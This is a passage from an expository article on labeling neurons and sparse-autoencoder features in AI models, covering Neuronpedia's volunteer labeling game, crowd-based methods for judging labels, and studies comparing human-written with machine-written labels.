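In his 2025 account, Lin reports that players submitted over 10,000 labels and that half of them scored higher than GPT-4's. In the beta test, players wrote more than 3,000 labels, and over half scored higher than GPT-4's. An early 2024 update on Manifund gives a larger total, about 20,000 explanations, and also lists about 10,000 checks. The 20,000 may include GPT-4's labels, but Lin did not break it down.

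If half of the volunteers' labels beat GPT-4's and half don't, the typical volunteer label is about as good as GPT-4's by this measure. The benefit of adding volunteers comes from having two labels to choose from, as these invented scores out of 100 show.

| | Neuron A | Neuron B | Neuron C | Neuron D | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's label | 20 | 50 | 30 | 60 | 40 |
| Volunteer's label | 40 | 30 | 50 | 40 | 40 |
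| Better of the two | 40 | 50 | 50 | 60 | 50 |

The volunteer's labels score higher than GPT-4's on two of the four neurons, and both sets average 40. Keeping the better label for each neuron raises the average to 50.

A second label from GPT-4 might have done the same. Scores vary between attempts, so if GPT-4 labeled every neuron twice under the same conditions, the second label would beat the first about half the time. Choi and colleagues found that the variation can be large when GPT-4o-mini writes several labels for the same neuron. Volunteers would be more useful than another machine attempt if they did well on the neurons that GPT-4 kept getting wrong. Testing this would require comparing their labels with second and third attempts by GPT-4, and Lin did not report such a comparison.

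The figure also counts labels rather than neurons. Suppose players write ten labels for five neurons. If each neuron gets two labels and one of them beats GPT-4's, half of the labels win and all five neurons end up with a better label. If one neuron gets six labels, five of which beat a poor label by GPT-4, and the other four neurons get one losing label each, half of the labels still win, but only one neuron ends up with a better label.

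Some of the game's rules helped the players. They could see GPT-4's label and improve on it, while GPT-4 had no access to theirs. They could also choose when to compete. A player who liked GPT-4's label would probably vote for it and move on, so the new labels were probably concentrated on neurons that GPT-4 had labeled badly.

Players could also try again after seeing their scores. One apologized on Neuronpedia for "spamming answers" on a neuron and explained, "I was experimenting with different phrasing to see if it would score better". This player thought GPT-4's label missed something important, so the extra attempts may have produced a better label. But rewording can raise a score without improving the player's understanding of the neuron. Another player replaced their first answer because the game didn't show it beating GPT-4, then admitted that the first had been slightly better.

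The scoring could also rank good labels too low, especially precise ones. Lin gave the example of a neuron that is most active on "cat" in phrases such as "blue cat", "white cat" and "black cat". The best label would be "cat with a color before it", but "the word *cat*" often scored higher. Similarly, "stop" had scored well for the "don't stop" neuron. One player complained that the correct answer had ranked very low, and another wrote that the top-scoring label was "accurate by overgeneralizing". A third, whose own label had scored highest for a unit, thought another player's was better.

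Lin acknowledged on Manifund that the game did not rescore old labels when somebody found a new passage that strongly activated the neuron. GPT-4's label and a player's label for the same neuron may therefore have been scored on different passages.

It is hard to know how far these effects cancel out. The result is decent evidence that volunteers could match GPT-4 on GPT-4's own kind of test when they could see its answers, but weak evidence that they understood the neurons better than GPT-4 did.

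### What players wanted to change

Several players worried about seeing other people's labels before forming their own opinion. One avoided looking at the labels for that reason and asked Lin to hide them until the player clicked. Lin had shown them to prevent duplicates, but he agreed that doing so risked confirmation bias, the tendency to favor evidence for what one already believes.

The game blocked only exact duplicates, so "banana" and "bananas" could both appear as labels for the same neuron. Lin explained that if players who thought the neuron was about bananas split their votes between the two, a worse label such as "cherry" could win. He considered having GPT-4 detect when a new label meant the same thing as an existing one and count it as a vote for the existing one. But small differences in wording sometimes led to very different scores, so an automatic merge could throw away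 the better label.

Players also cast few votes: just over 500 by the full release, compared with more than 3,000 labels written. They could vote for a label but not against one, and some asked for a way to record that none of the labels fit. A player might skip a neuron out of boredom, confusion, or a belief that it had no single meaning, and the skip alone did not show which.

A daily limit on new labels frustrated the keenest players. Lin was paying for the machine scoring himself, so he at first allowed each person three new labels a day, and soon raised this to ten. One player reached the limit just as they were getting into the game, and another after about 20 puzzles. Players suggested scoring only the labels that other people had voted for, or letting people continue without scores. Lin liked the idea of letting players save drafts, but there were too few votes to decide which labels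 to score.

Some of the text players saw came from web pages that included erotica, and a player asked for a way to avoid it. Lin found that nearly every neuron had at least one passage that was explicit or that a filter would flag as explicit. Skipping those neurons would have left almost nothing to label, so he let players hide individual passages instead. He left the filter off by default because hiding passages could make labels less accurate.

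The hardest problem was making the work fun. Lin pointed out that winning a puzzle like Wordle feels fair because it has a definite solution, which a neuron lacks. A player who had found the right pattern could lose to a vaguer label. Easy puzzles could have kept people playing, but they would have been less useful to researchers.

### Why Lin closed the game

Lin closed the game in early 2024 and turned Neuronpedia into a platform for researchers. In 2025 he explained that the game was interesting but served "one facet of a specific research question", while a platform could help more people with more kinds of work. He did not blame the quality of the volunteers' labels. He credits the change of direction to Joseph Bloom, an interpretability researcher who was training SAEs on GPT-2 Small.

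The change was quick. At the end of January 2024, Lin (2024) examined directions that OpenAI had found in GPT-2 Small in a post titled *Exploring OpenAI's Latent Directions*. His progress update on Manifund linked to the post as a demonstration of new research tools but also announced two new game modes. In the next update, he said he was "sunsetting" the game.

By then the site was working with SAE features instead of neurons. When Lin launched the game, he listed several ways it could fail, including that neurons might be the wrong thing to study. Several researchers told him they thought so, and some offered him SAE features. Bloom's SAEs then added about 295,000 feature pages, almost 15 times the number of explanations the site had collected by early 2024. Volunteers working at that rate could not have kept up, even if every new label had been excellent.

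By February 9, 2024, Lin had also used up his grants and was paying for the site himself while working more than 70 hours a week. This doesn't fully explain the decision, because the research platform needed money too. But the platform was easier to justify to funders, since researchers were already using it. The Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants for work on risks from AI and other technologies, later supported the new version.

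### What became of the labels

Lin seems never to have finished the explainer he planned to train on the volunteers' labels. At the game's full release, he believed he had enough data to train a better scorer and said that work was in progress. In his 2025 history, he mentions the trained explainer only as something he had hoped for and names no finished model.

Choi and colleagues later carried out much the same plan without volunteers. One step of their training used 100,000 machine-written labels, about ten times as many as Lin reported from the entire game. The volunteers' labels could still have helped if they included insights missing from the model's labels, but nobody appears to have tested this.

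At least some of the labels are public. Layer 6 neuron pages still show users' labels next to those by language models. Neuronpedia's *Privacy Policy & Terms of Use* allows the site to credit contributors by username and export their labels for researchers, without their email addresses. Its *API and Exports* page describes bulk downloads for some SAEs and an interface that lets programs retrieve explanations. When Lin made the site's code open source in March 2025, he also released all of its public data.

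A researcher could therefore collect volunteers' labels and score them again with a current model. Lin's original comparison would be harder to repeat, because neurons 1000 and 2478 have labels but no scores, and a new scorer might rank the labels differently from the one used in the game.

### What people contribute now

Visitors to Neuronpedia can still write labels. Neuronpedia's *SAE Features* explains how to add one, vote for an existing one, comment on a feature or test it with new text. But a person who dislikes a label can now ask a language model for another. On a 2026 page for the first neuron in GPT-2 Small, Neuronpedia credits a user with triggering a label that GPT-5 wrote. GPT-4 Turbo had described the neuron as responding to names of people or places, while GPT-5's label mentions a particular basketball player and sequences of repeated numerals.

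Neuronpedia's *Introduction* credits the explanations in its collection of neurons to "community researchers". The collection covers millions of neurons, so the researchers probably used language models to write most of the explanations and then uploaded the results.

Most of the contributions Neuronpedia now asks for are more technical. By June 2025, users had generated almost 5,000 attribution graphs, diagrams of how a model's features combine to produce its next token. Lin thanked outside programmers for improving the site's code. *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, April 2026) invited people to help fill a shared map of interpretability tools, papers and replications.

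The same post features a project by Michael Kenney, who works in the physical sciences and machine learning. He analyzed attribution graphs with a method that biologists use to find recurring patterns in networks. Lin and colleagues argue that AI research agents are especially unlikely to have ideas like this, which gives people an edge "for now". This new argument for outside contributors depends on their expertise in another field, whereas the game required only careful reading.

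In July 2026, Neuronpedia asked for contributions to its collection of Jacobian lenses, tools that show which concepts a model represents at each token. Each model needs its own fitted lens, and Neuronpedia particularly wanted lenses for larger models.

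## The case for using people to judge labels, not write them

There are too many SAE features for volunteers to label, but a few people can check a sample of the labels a language model has written. That is enough to estimate how good the labels are overall. Suppose researchers draw 100 labels at random from a million, and careful judges find 20 of them wrong. The share of wrong labels in the million is then probably between 12% and 28%. The range would be about the same for ten million labels, because it depends much more on the size of the sample than on the size of the collection.

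Human judges can also catch mistakes that language models share. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes automated labeling as a loop in which one language model writes a label and another scores it, so an error that both make can go unnoticed. The same is true of agents that test and revise their own labels, since a language model still makes the final judgment.

Judging a label is also easier than writing one, and yes-or-no answers are easier to combine than differently worded labels. How useful the answers are depends on the question people are asked.

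### Does the label fit the strongest examples?

Researchers most often ask whether a label describes a unit's top-activating examples. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) shows that this question measures only recall. If a neuron in an image model is active only on dalmatians, the labels "dalmatian", "dog" and "animal" all get a perfect score, because every top image fits all three.

### Can people predict which image activates a unit?

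Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, tested how well people could predict which images activate a unit in GoogLeNet, an older image classifier. Each participant saw nine photographs that strongly activated the unit and nine that activated it least, then chose which of two new photographs also activated it strongly. The ten participants were right 92% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When the researchers replaced the reference photographs with synthetic images, generated to activate the unit as strongly as possible, accuracy fell to 82%.

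In a second experiment, with 23 participants, Borowski and colleagues found no significant difference between people who were familiar with this kind of network and those who were not. This is encouraging for using untrained judges, although 23 people are too few to rule out a modest gap.

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, moved the task to Amazon Mechanical Turk. More than 1,900 workers gave over 130,000 responses about 767 units in nine models. The researchers kept only 76,000 responses and rejected most of the rest for poor quality. With photographs as references, workers answered correctly about 80% of the time.

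That was the easiest version of the task, in which one new image was among the most activating in the whole collection and the other was among the least. When the researchers repeated it for two of the models with slightly less extreme images, from around the 99th percentile of the unit's activations, accuracy dropped sharply. Workers who could recognize a unit's strongest activations had learned much less about how it responds to other images.

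People can also get the right answer without understanding the unit. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) replaced the strongly activating references with images from the middle of the ranking, which reveal almost nothing about the unit. Participants still did better than guessing, choosing correctly 60% of the time for ResNet-50, a common image classifier, and 54% for another called ViT-B/32. The least activating images were still on the screen, so participants could rule out whichever new image looked more like those. This advantage was larger for ResNet-50, which had scored higher than ViT-B/32 in the earlier Mechanical Turk study. After Colin and colleagues adjusted for it, ViT-B/32 scored higher.

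They therefore designed two tasks with no wrong option to eliminate. In both, a participant first sees the images that activate a feature most strongly. In the first task, the participant then clicks the part of a new image where the feature should be active, and software scores the click by how active the feature is at that spot. In the second, the participant describes the feature in a few words, and software scores the description by how well it matches the images and how closely it agrees with other people's descriptions.

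Colin and colleagues used these tasks on SAE features from six image models and analyzed the answers of 377 participants. People were most confident about features from DINOv2, yet they were worst at locating those features and agreed least about their meaning. A judge's confidence may therefore be weak evidence that a label is right.

People worked from images in all of these experiments, so the results show how easy a unit is to understand, not whether a given label is correct. Researchers could test a label the same way by showing it in place of the reference images. EleutherAI's detection test does this, with a language model as the judge.

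### Where is the concept present?

Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Top Activations*, asked people only about the concept. The paper is the final version of the 2025 paper that measured how often crowd workers make mistakes about simple concepts. Each worker saw a label and 15 images, and selected the images that showed the concept. The researchers then calculated the correlation between these answers and the neuron's activations, using the same formula that the simulation score applies to simulated activations.

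Correlation penalizes labels that are too broad or too narrow. Suppose 50 of 50,000 images show dalmatians, 5,000 show dogs of any breed, and the neuron is on for every dalmatian image and off for all others. With perfect judges, the label "dalmatian" would score 1 and "dog" would score 0.09.

The drawback is cost. Each judgment about one image cost 0.4 cents, including Mechanical Turk's fee, so testing a single label with three judgments on each of the collection's 50,000 images would have cost $600.

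### Choosing which images to show

Showing people a random sample of images would take less effort, but it works badly for rare concepts. If 50 of 50,000 images show the concept, a random sample of 180 will contain none of them about five times in six.

Oikarinen and colleagues instead used importance sampling, which picks informative images more often and then corrects for having done so. An image has a large effect on the correlation when the neuron's activation and the presence of the concept are both far from their averages. The researchers knew the activations but not where the concept was present, so they estimated its presence with SigLIP, a cheap model that rates how well an image matches a piece of text. They gave image *x* this chance of selection:

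*q*(*x*) = 0.8 *s*(*x*) + 0.2 *p*(*x*)

Here *p*(*x*) is the image's chance of selection in an ordinary random sample, and *s*(*x*) is larger for images that are likely to matter more to the correlation, according to SigLIP's estimates. Each answer is weighted by *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*), so an image with 100 times its ordinary chance of selection counts for a hundredth as much. This keeps the oversampled images from biasing the result. The random part of the formula gives every image at least a fifth of its ordinary chance, so an image with an inaccurate SigLIP estimate can still be selected, and no image counts for more than five times its ordinary weight.

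With this method, Oikarinen and colleagues needed about one thirteenth as many images for the same accuracy. The reduction depended heavily on how well SigLIP recognized the concept. With 180 images per neuron and no mistakes by the judges, the method cut the average error in the correlation from 68% to 9% for concepts that SigLIP recognized almost perfectly. For concepts that it could barely recognize, which are the ones for which researchers most need people, the error was about 27% with or without the method.

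### Combining unreliable answers

Crowd workers make many mistakes. In 2025, Oikarinen and colleagues estimated the error rate at 13% from a test with five neurons. They estimated it at 23% from their final test, which covered ten neurons with 600 images each and nine workers per image.

When a concept is rare, wrong selections at this error rate far outnumber correct ones. Suppose again that 50 of 50,000 images show the concept, and that one worker judges each image. The workers will correctly select about 39 of the 50 but wrongly select about 11,500 of the other 49,950. A label that fits an on-off neuron perfectly would then score about 0.04 instead of 1.

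Having several workers judge each image helps, but a majority vote uses their answers crudely. It treats two votes out of three as settling the matter, however unlikely the concept was to begin with. The researchers used Bayes' rule instead. They started with a prior, the probability that the concept is present before anyone has looked, and updated it with the workers' answers. If the prior is *π* and *k* of three workers answer yes, the probability that the concept is present is

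*P* = *πa* / [*πa* + (1 − *π*)*b*]

where *a* = 0.77ᵏ × 0.23³⁻ᵏ is the chance of those answers if the concept is present, and *b* = 0.23ᵏ × 0.77³⁻ᵏ is their chance if it is absent.

The researchers tried two kinds of prior, a flat 5% for every image and SigLIP's estimate for the particular image. The last column below shows an image that SigLIP rated at 50%.

| Workers answering yes | Majority vote | Flat prior of 5% | SigLIP prior of 50% |
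|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | Present | 66% | 97% |
| 2 of 3 | Present | 15% | 77% |
| 1 of 3 | Absent | 1.5% | 23% |
| 0 of 3 | Absent | 0.1% | 3% |

If two out of three people vote for a concept, it is probably absent under the flat prior but probably present if SigLIP's output was inconclusive. With the 2025 version's lower error rate and a flat prior of 1%, the probability that the concept is present would have been 75% after three votes and only 6% after two.

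The researchers used these probabilities directly in the correlation, without rounding them to yes or no. Flat priors from 2% to 20% all worked well for this. The formula assumes that workers make mistakes independently. If an image is ambiguous, all three may make the same mistake, and their agreement is then weaker evidence than the formula implies.

This way of pooling answers cut the number of ratings needed per image by a factor of about 3. Together with importance sampling, it cut the total cost by a factor of about 40. Oikarinen and colleagues tested 1,000 labels for $2,160, with 180 images per label and three workers per image. They estimated that reaching the same accuracy with random sampling and majority votes would have cost about $90,000. In the 2025 version, they had claimed larger savings, by a factor of about 30 from sampling and 5 from pooling.

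Even with both methods, they expected each correlation to be off by 20% to 25% on average. A single label's score is therefore rough, and averages over many neurons are more reliable.

### Which labels did best

Five automated methods produced the 1,000 labels, each labeling 100 neurons in ResNet-50 and 100 in ViT-B/16, a newer type of image classifier.

- **Linear Explanations** can describe a neuron as a weighted sum of concepts, such as 3 × dog + 2 × cat. In this study each label had only one concept.
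- **CLIP-Dissect** finds a matching concept with the help of CLIP, a model similar to SigLIP.
- **INVERT** picks the image category that best separates the neuron's active images from its inactive ones.
- **Describe-and-Dissect** has language models write a detailed description from the top-activating images.
- **MAIA** is the agent that runs its own experiments, here with GPT-4o.

The researchers also scored the methods automatically, with SigLIP judging every image in place of people. The table gives the average correlations.

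| Method | ResNet-50, SigLIP only | ResNet-50, people with SigLIP prior | ResNet-50, people with flat prior | ViT-B/16, SigLIP only | ViT-B/16, people with SigLIP prior | ViT-B/16, people with flat prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations | 0.241 | 0.180 | 0.126 | 0.297 | 0.245 | 0.102 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.190 | 0.136 | 0.102 | 0.185 | 0.157 | 0.093 |
| INVERT | 0.187 | 0.147 | 0.098 | 0.134 | 0.117 | 0.064 |
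| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.153 | 0.118 | 0.101 | 0.105 | 0.090 | 0.069 |
| MAIA | 0.140 | 0.099 | 0.088 | 0.150 | 0.126 | 0.056 |

Linear Explanations came first in every column. Oikarinen and colleagues think this is because it was the only method designed to fit a neuron's whole range of activations, and correlation measures fit across that whole range. Describe-and-Dissect and MAIA, which use language models to write labels, did no better than the simpler methods. They concentrated on the strongest activations, so their labels were often too specific. The quality of their labels also varied. MAIA sometimes returned only "Undetermined Selectivity", but its label for one neuron, "Vibrant Green Elements in Nature", was among the best.

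This is evidence against having language models write the labels, but only for older models. Describe-and-Dissect ran on Llama 3.1 8B, which, like GPT-4o, dates from 2024. The study included no human-written labels, so it does not show whether volunteers would have done better.

When SigLIP supplied the prior, human ratings ranked the methods in nearly the same order as SigLIP alone. The order was identical for ViT-B/16, and for ResNet-50 only CLIP-Dissect and INVERT changed places. But the two rankings were not independent, because SigLIP was also used to help choose the images that people saw, and the top-ranked method had learned its labels from SigLIP's outputs. With the flat prior, MAIA dropped from third to last on ViT-B/16, and Linear Explanations' lead over CLIP-Dissect was no longer statistically significant for either model.

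A separate test gives some further support to the winning method, Linear Explanations. The researchers used labels from four of the methods, leaving out MAIA, to find neurons that could recognize new categories of image. The labels from Linear Explanations led to the best neurons on all three sets of categories, although they beat CLIP-Dissect's by only a tiny margin on one set.

The study also raises doubts about how much people added. Oikarinen and colleagues report that SigLIP alone had only about 15% more error than their human study. SigLIP was as accurate as roughly 800 unaided human judgments per label, and the main study bought only 540. People alone did best with more than about 1,000 judgments per label, at a cost of about $4. These comparisons favor SigLIP because they used ordinary image categories that the researchers chose for being unambiguous. People may add more where concepts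 are unusual or hard to recognize.

### What the crowd could not check

Crowd workers are not experts, so the researchers warn that their method may favor simple labels over complex ones that require specialist knowledge. They add that testing the complex labels may require expert judges.

Raters' care matters as well as their knowledge. On the ten test neurons, the workers' agreement beyond chance was 0.40, where 1 is perfect. Three of the paper's authors rated some of the same images and reached 0.77. In the main study, agreement among workers was only 0.27 for ResNet-50 and 0.19 for ViT-B/16, partly because some labels were vague.

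The study covered only later-layer neurons in image models. The researchers expect labels written by language models to do better on SAE features, whose top examples represent them more fully. People can also judge text. In *C²R* (2026), three people did the same task as a language model, predicting the activations of SAE features, and agreed with it 97.3% of the time. But reading 15 passages takes longer than glancing at 15 images, so each judgment would probably cost more.

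The study also did not test labels that describe a unit's effect on the model's output. Workers cannot see that effect the way they can see a dog in an image. For *From Input to Output*, two interpretability researchers rated how plausible explanations of 40 SAE features were. The explanations covered both what activates a feature and what it does to the output, but a plausible explanation can still be wrong. A stricter test would have judges predict how the output changes when someone strengthens the feature.

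### Spreading expert judgments over more features

Checking a random sample of labels shows how many are wrong but not which of the unchecked ones are. To address this, Kim and colleagues built a visual tool for experts who already know how SAE features behave. They say researchers who inspect features by hand typically look at about a hundred.

In their system, three language models each label every feature, and three automated tests score the labels. The expert sees where the labels and scores agree, along with the examples that activate the feature, and works through three questions:

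1. Do two similar features divide one concept arbitrarily? Two features might each be active on some mathematical terms, with no meaningful difference between the two sets.
2. If not, do the labels describe what the feature's examples have in common?
3. If they don't, what went wrong? The labels may have missed a pattern in the wording, such as a shared prefix, or a pattern in the context, such as a topic. Or the examples may have nothing in common, in which case the fault lies with the feature.

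A researcher can use the answers to choose a repair. If the old label missed a prefix, the researcher can ask for a new one, but rewording the label won't help if the feature is active on unrelated text.

A classifier learns from the expert's answers and applies them to the features nobody has inspected. It also recommends which features to inspect next, starting with typical ones, then borderline cases, and finally those on which several versions of the classifier disagree. Three experts tried the system on a set of 16,384 features.

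The method assumes that features with similar labels, scores and activations have similar faults. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the three labelers may share a bias. They added the automated scores for this reason, but language models produce those too. If all three labels for a feature contain the same mistake and still score well, the feature will look much like one with correct labels. The classifier would probably approve it, and an expert following the recommendations would have little reason to look at it.

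## Do people write more accurate labels?

OpenAI's contractors wrote better labels than GPT-4 in 2023. Later comparisons have mostly ended in ties or narrow wins for the model. None of them included volunteers, and several favored one side for reasons unrelated to how well it interpreted the unit.

The Bills, Choi, Paulo and MAIA teams all compared machine-written labels with human ones, as did two other groups. In *Explaining black box text modules in natural language with language models* (2023), Chandan Singh, Aliyah Hsu and colleagues used a method called SASC to label parts of BERT, an early Google language model. In *C²R* (2026), Jin, Wang and colleagues had three people label SAE features in Google's Gemma 2 2B.

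| Study | Who wrote the human labels | What they labeled | Basis for comparison | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bills and colleagues | Contractors | Neurons in GPT-2 XL | Probably GPT-4's simulations | People did better |
| SASC | Human annotators | Factors in BERT, an early kind of feature | The factor's response to text written from the label | Model 1.6, people 1.0 |
| MAIA | People with MAIA's instructions and tools | Artificial neurons with known answers | Human judges | Slight preference for the model |
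| Choi and colleagues | One of the paper's authors | 100 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | A trained simulator | Model 0.61, person 0.55 |
| Paulo and colleagues | People the paper does not identify | 100 SAE features | Mainly Llama 3.1 70B | Near-ties on fuzzing and detection, people ahead on simulation |
| Jin and colleagues | Three paid annotators from a university | 30 SAE features | Agreement with GPT-5-mini | 97.3% of predictions matched |

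### Where people did better

Bills and colleagues reported in one sentence of OpenAI's announcement that the contractors' labels beat GPT-4's. They gave no figure and presented the result as a sign that GPT-4 had room to improve. The sentence appears in a list of ways to raise simulation scores, so GPT-4 probably graded both sets of labels. If it did, bias toward its own wording can't explain the result, because it scored the contractors' labels higher than its own. But GPT-4's labels averaged only about 0.15, so the contractors had a low score to beat.

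Paulo and colleagues used 100 features, compared with the 35 that one researcher labeled in EleutherAI's earlier experiments. The table gives the median score for each group of labels.

| Who wrote the labels | Fuzzing | Detection | Embedding | Simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.36 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.29 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
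| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.26 |
| Nobody (random labels) | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.51 | −0.02 |

The embedding test takes little compute. It uses a small model to turn the label and each passage into lists of numbers, then measures how similar the lists are. The score is the chance that a passage on which the feature is active resembles the label more than a passage on which it is inactive.

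People and the two large models scored almost the same on fuzzing and detection. The comparison is inexact because people labeled only 100 features, while the tests of different explainers generally used more than 500. Even so, scores varied far more between features than between labelers. On fuzzing, the middle half of the human labels scored between 0.66 and 0.85, and the middle half of Llama 3.1 70B's scored between 0.67 and 0.86. Similarly, Choi and colleagues found that the model tended to score badly on the neurons where their human expert scored badly. For many units, then, a low score may depend more on the unit or the scorer than on who wrote the label.

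The human lead on simulation, 0.36 to 0.29, is harder to dismiss because Llama 3.1 70B was the usual scorer in these experiments, and any bias toward its own labels would have put the human labels at a disadvantage. Simulation requires more exact labels than fuzzing, so people may have been more precise about the words involved.

There are two reasons to be cautious about people's lead on simulation scores. Fuzzing scores usually rise and fall with simulation scores, yet people had no lead on fuzzing. Paulo and colleagues also report that the middle half of the human simulation scores lay between 0.32 and 0.39, a surprisingly narrow range for a test on which individual labels elsewhere in the paper scored 0.04, 0.19 and 0.73. The range may instead describe the uncertainty in the median. If so, the human lead would probably still be real, but it would be weak evidence of how often a person's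 label beats a model's on a given feature.

### Where the model did better

Choi and colleagues compared the model with a strong human labeler. To find one, they had four experts each label several neurons. The expert with consistently higher scores, an author of the paper, then labeled 100 more. This expert saw the same pool of top-activating examples as the model but not the model's labels, and could check a label's score before revising it. The work took six hours. The model's labels still scored higher on 75 of the 100 neurons.

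The simulator that graded these labels was trained on similar machine-written labels, so it might have scored that style higher. The researchers therefore repeated the grading with Llama 3.1 70B, prompted as OpenAI had prompted GPT-4. The average scores fell to 0.38 for the model's labels and 0.34 for the expert's, and the model's label scored higher on 65 neurons, down from 75. A gap this large would arise by chance about one time in 50 if the two were equally good. The trained simulator may have exaggerated the model's lead, but it doesn't fully explain it.

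The number of attempts matters more. The expert wrote about three labels per neuron and the model wrote 25, and each side entered its best. If all 28 labels were equally good on average and their scores varied at random, the best label would be one of the model's on 25 out of 28 neurons, or 89%. The model won on 75% or 65%, depending on the grader, so a single label from the expert may have been better than a single label from the model.

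This calculation is rough. The model's 25 labels probably resembled one another, which would make them worth fewer than 25 independent attempts. The expert could also learn from each score before trying again. The researchers chose each side's best label on one set of passages and compared the winners on another, so the outcome depended partly on chance. Still, the result is better evidence that making many inexpensive attempts helps than that the model understood the neurons better.

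One published example also shows that a difference in score can mean little. Both labels for the neuron describe terms from reinforcement learning, a method of training AI by trial and error. The model's label scored 0.83 and gives three examples, including "off-policy". The expert's label scored 0.74 and gives a longer list that includes "efficiency", "converge" and "outcome measures". A researcher would learn much the same from either label, yet their scores differ by more than the average gap between the model and the expert. The longer list may have led the simulator to expect activity on ordinary words such as "efficiency".

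SASC's labels beat human labels by a wider margin. SASC collects the short phrases that most activate a unit, and a language model summarizes them as a label. The same model then writes new text to fit the label. The label's score is how much more strongly the unit responds to this text than to unrelated text, measured in standard deviations of its activation. SASC's labels averaged 1.6 and the human labels 1.0, and SASC's label scored higher for 61% of the factors.

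This test mainly measures precision. For example, the label "*stop* after *don't*" would score very well even though it misses the cases with "won't". A person who wrote a broader and more complete label could score lower than a model whose label covered only part of the pattern. SASC also had an advantage because the same language model wrote its labels and the test text, and that model may have interpreted its own wording more accurately than a person's.

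In the MAIA study, people took the model's place as experimenter. Atkinson and Feucht write that these people received the same instructions and tools as MAIA, so they could generate images and test their ideas instead of only reading examples. The MAIA researchers then built artificial neurons whose correct labels they knew. Human judges clearly preferred MAIA's labels to those of MILAN, an older method that labels a neuron in one step, but only slightly preferred MAIA's labels to the human experimenters'.

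The result is close to a tie, but it is useful evidence because a correct answer existed, both the people and the model could run experiments, and the grading wasn't done by a language model. It suggests that in 2024 a model with good tools could already label simple visual neurons about as well as a person. It is weaker evidence about text, where a feature may depend on grammar or a distant word.

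### Comparisons from 2026

The annotators in Jin and colleagues' study were more like volunteers than Choi and colleagues' expert was. The researchers recruited them at a university, paid them the standard campus rate for research participants, and described their English as high-school level. Each annotator labeled 30 features. For each feature, they read 15 passages with the active words highlighted and described the pattern in a sentence of up to 30 words. They then predicted which of 15 new passages would activate the feature, making 450 predictions per annotator.

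A language model wrote a label from the same kind of examples, and GPT-5-mini used the label to make the predictions. The three annotators matched GPT-5-mini's predictions 97.8%, 96.7% and 97.6% of the time.

Jin and colleagues used this agreement to justify using GPT-5-mini as the judge in the rest of their study. They did not report whether the annotators or GPT-5-mini were right more often, but their accuracy can differ by at most 2.7 percentage points on average. Every prediction was a yes or a no, so exactly one of them was right whenever they disagreed, and they disagreed on an average of 2.7% of predictions. GPT-5-mini was right about 92% of the time on larger samples of features from the same kinds of SAE, which would put the annotators' accuracy between about 89% and 95%.

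A gap of 2.7 points would still be a third of GPT-5-mini's errors, so the study doesn't rule out a useful human advantage. It also used fairly easy passages. In a sample test for a feature active on words such as "round" and "circular", nine of the 15 passages are about unrelated subjects, such as Facebook and a football team's search for a coach. The one difficult passage mentions the "eleventh round" of a sports series. To get it right, a labeler would need to know whether the feature responds to the shape or to the word. A test with more passages like this would separate good labels from mediocre ones much better.

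The annotators also had an advantage over GPT-5-mini, which worked from the written label. They had read the examples before making predictions, so they could use details they had noticed but never written down. This makes the result less informative about the labels. A stricter test would give each annotator's label to somebody who had not seen the examples.

Other recent studies had people check a model's decisions, and agreement was sometimes much lower. For *Mechanistic Knobs in LLMs* (2026), three psychologists and Qwen3-235B, an open model from Alibaba, judged whether each of 723 candidate features was valid. The psychologists discussed their disagreements and kept 138. Qwen kept 286, including 103 of the psychologists' choices. They disagreed on 218 candidates, or 30%, mostly because Qwen accepted features that the psychologists rejected.

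The researchers treated the psychologists' consensus as the correct answer, so this comparison could not have shown Qwen doing better than the psychologists. But it suggests that people with relevant expertise apply stricter standards than a model does, a difference that would not show up with simple features about words and shapes. In the researchers' final procedure, a psychologist reviews the machine-written labels and refers uncertain cases to a panel of three.

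*Less is Enough* (2026) reports a more favorable result, concluding that GPT-4o-mini was reliable enough for the study's purposes. The model selected features as relevant to a task, such as detecting toxic text, and two graduate-level annotators independently checked 100 of its selections for each task. But the annotators saw only features that the model had selected, so they could identify irrelevant features it had included but not relevant ones it had missed.

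### The mistakes people make

*Sparse Feature Circuits*, by Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), gives the best description of the mistakes people make when labeling features. They traced how groups of features in Pythia-70M, a very small language model, work together to produce a behavior. They also asked people to describe features and neurons and to rate each one's interpretability from 0 to 100.

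The annotators, whom the paper calls crowdworkers, were machine learning researchers interested in AI safety. Marks and colleagues recruited them through the Slack channel of ARENA, an AI safety training program. Each annotator saw the tokens on which a unit was most active, the output tokens most affected by switching it off, and a series of passages with the activations shaded blue.

The annotators often named a topic and overlooked grammar. For example, they might label a feature that responded to plural nouns "text about politics". Marks and colleagues call this a common error but don't say how often it occurred. They also didn't compare these labels with machine-written ones, so the study can't show whether a language model would have done better.

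For some of these features, the error would have hidden what the researchers wanted to know. For example, they studied how Pythia-70M chooses a verb that agrees with its subject, as in "The secretaries near the cars have", which requires tracking whether the subject is singular or plural. If someone labels the feature that detects plural nouns "politics" because many of its examples come from political news, the label doesn't explain how the model chooses the verb.

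The ratings are consistent with people finding features about grammar harder to interpret than features about meaning. Features important for verb agreement averaged 62.3 out of 100 for interpretability, while those important for guessing a person's profession from a short biography averaged 81.5. The two groups probably differ in other ways too, so this is only suggestive. Both groups scored higher than randomly chosen features (52.8) and random neurons (32.6).

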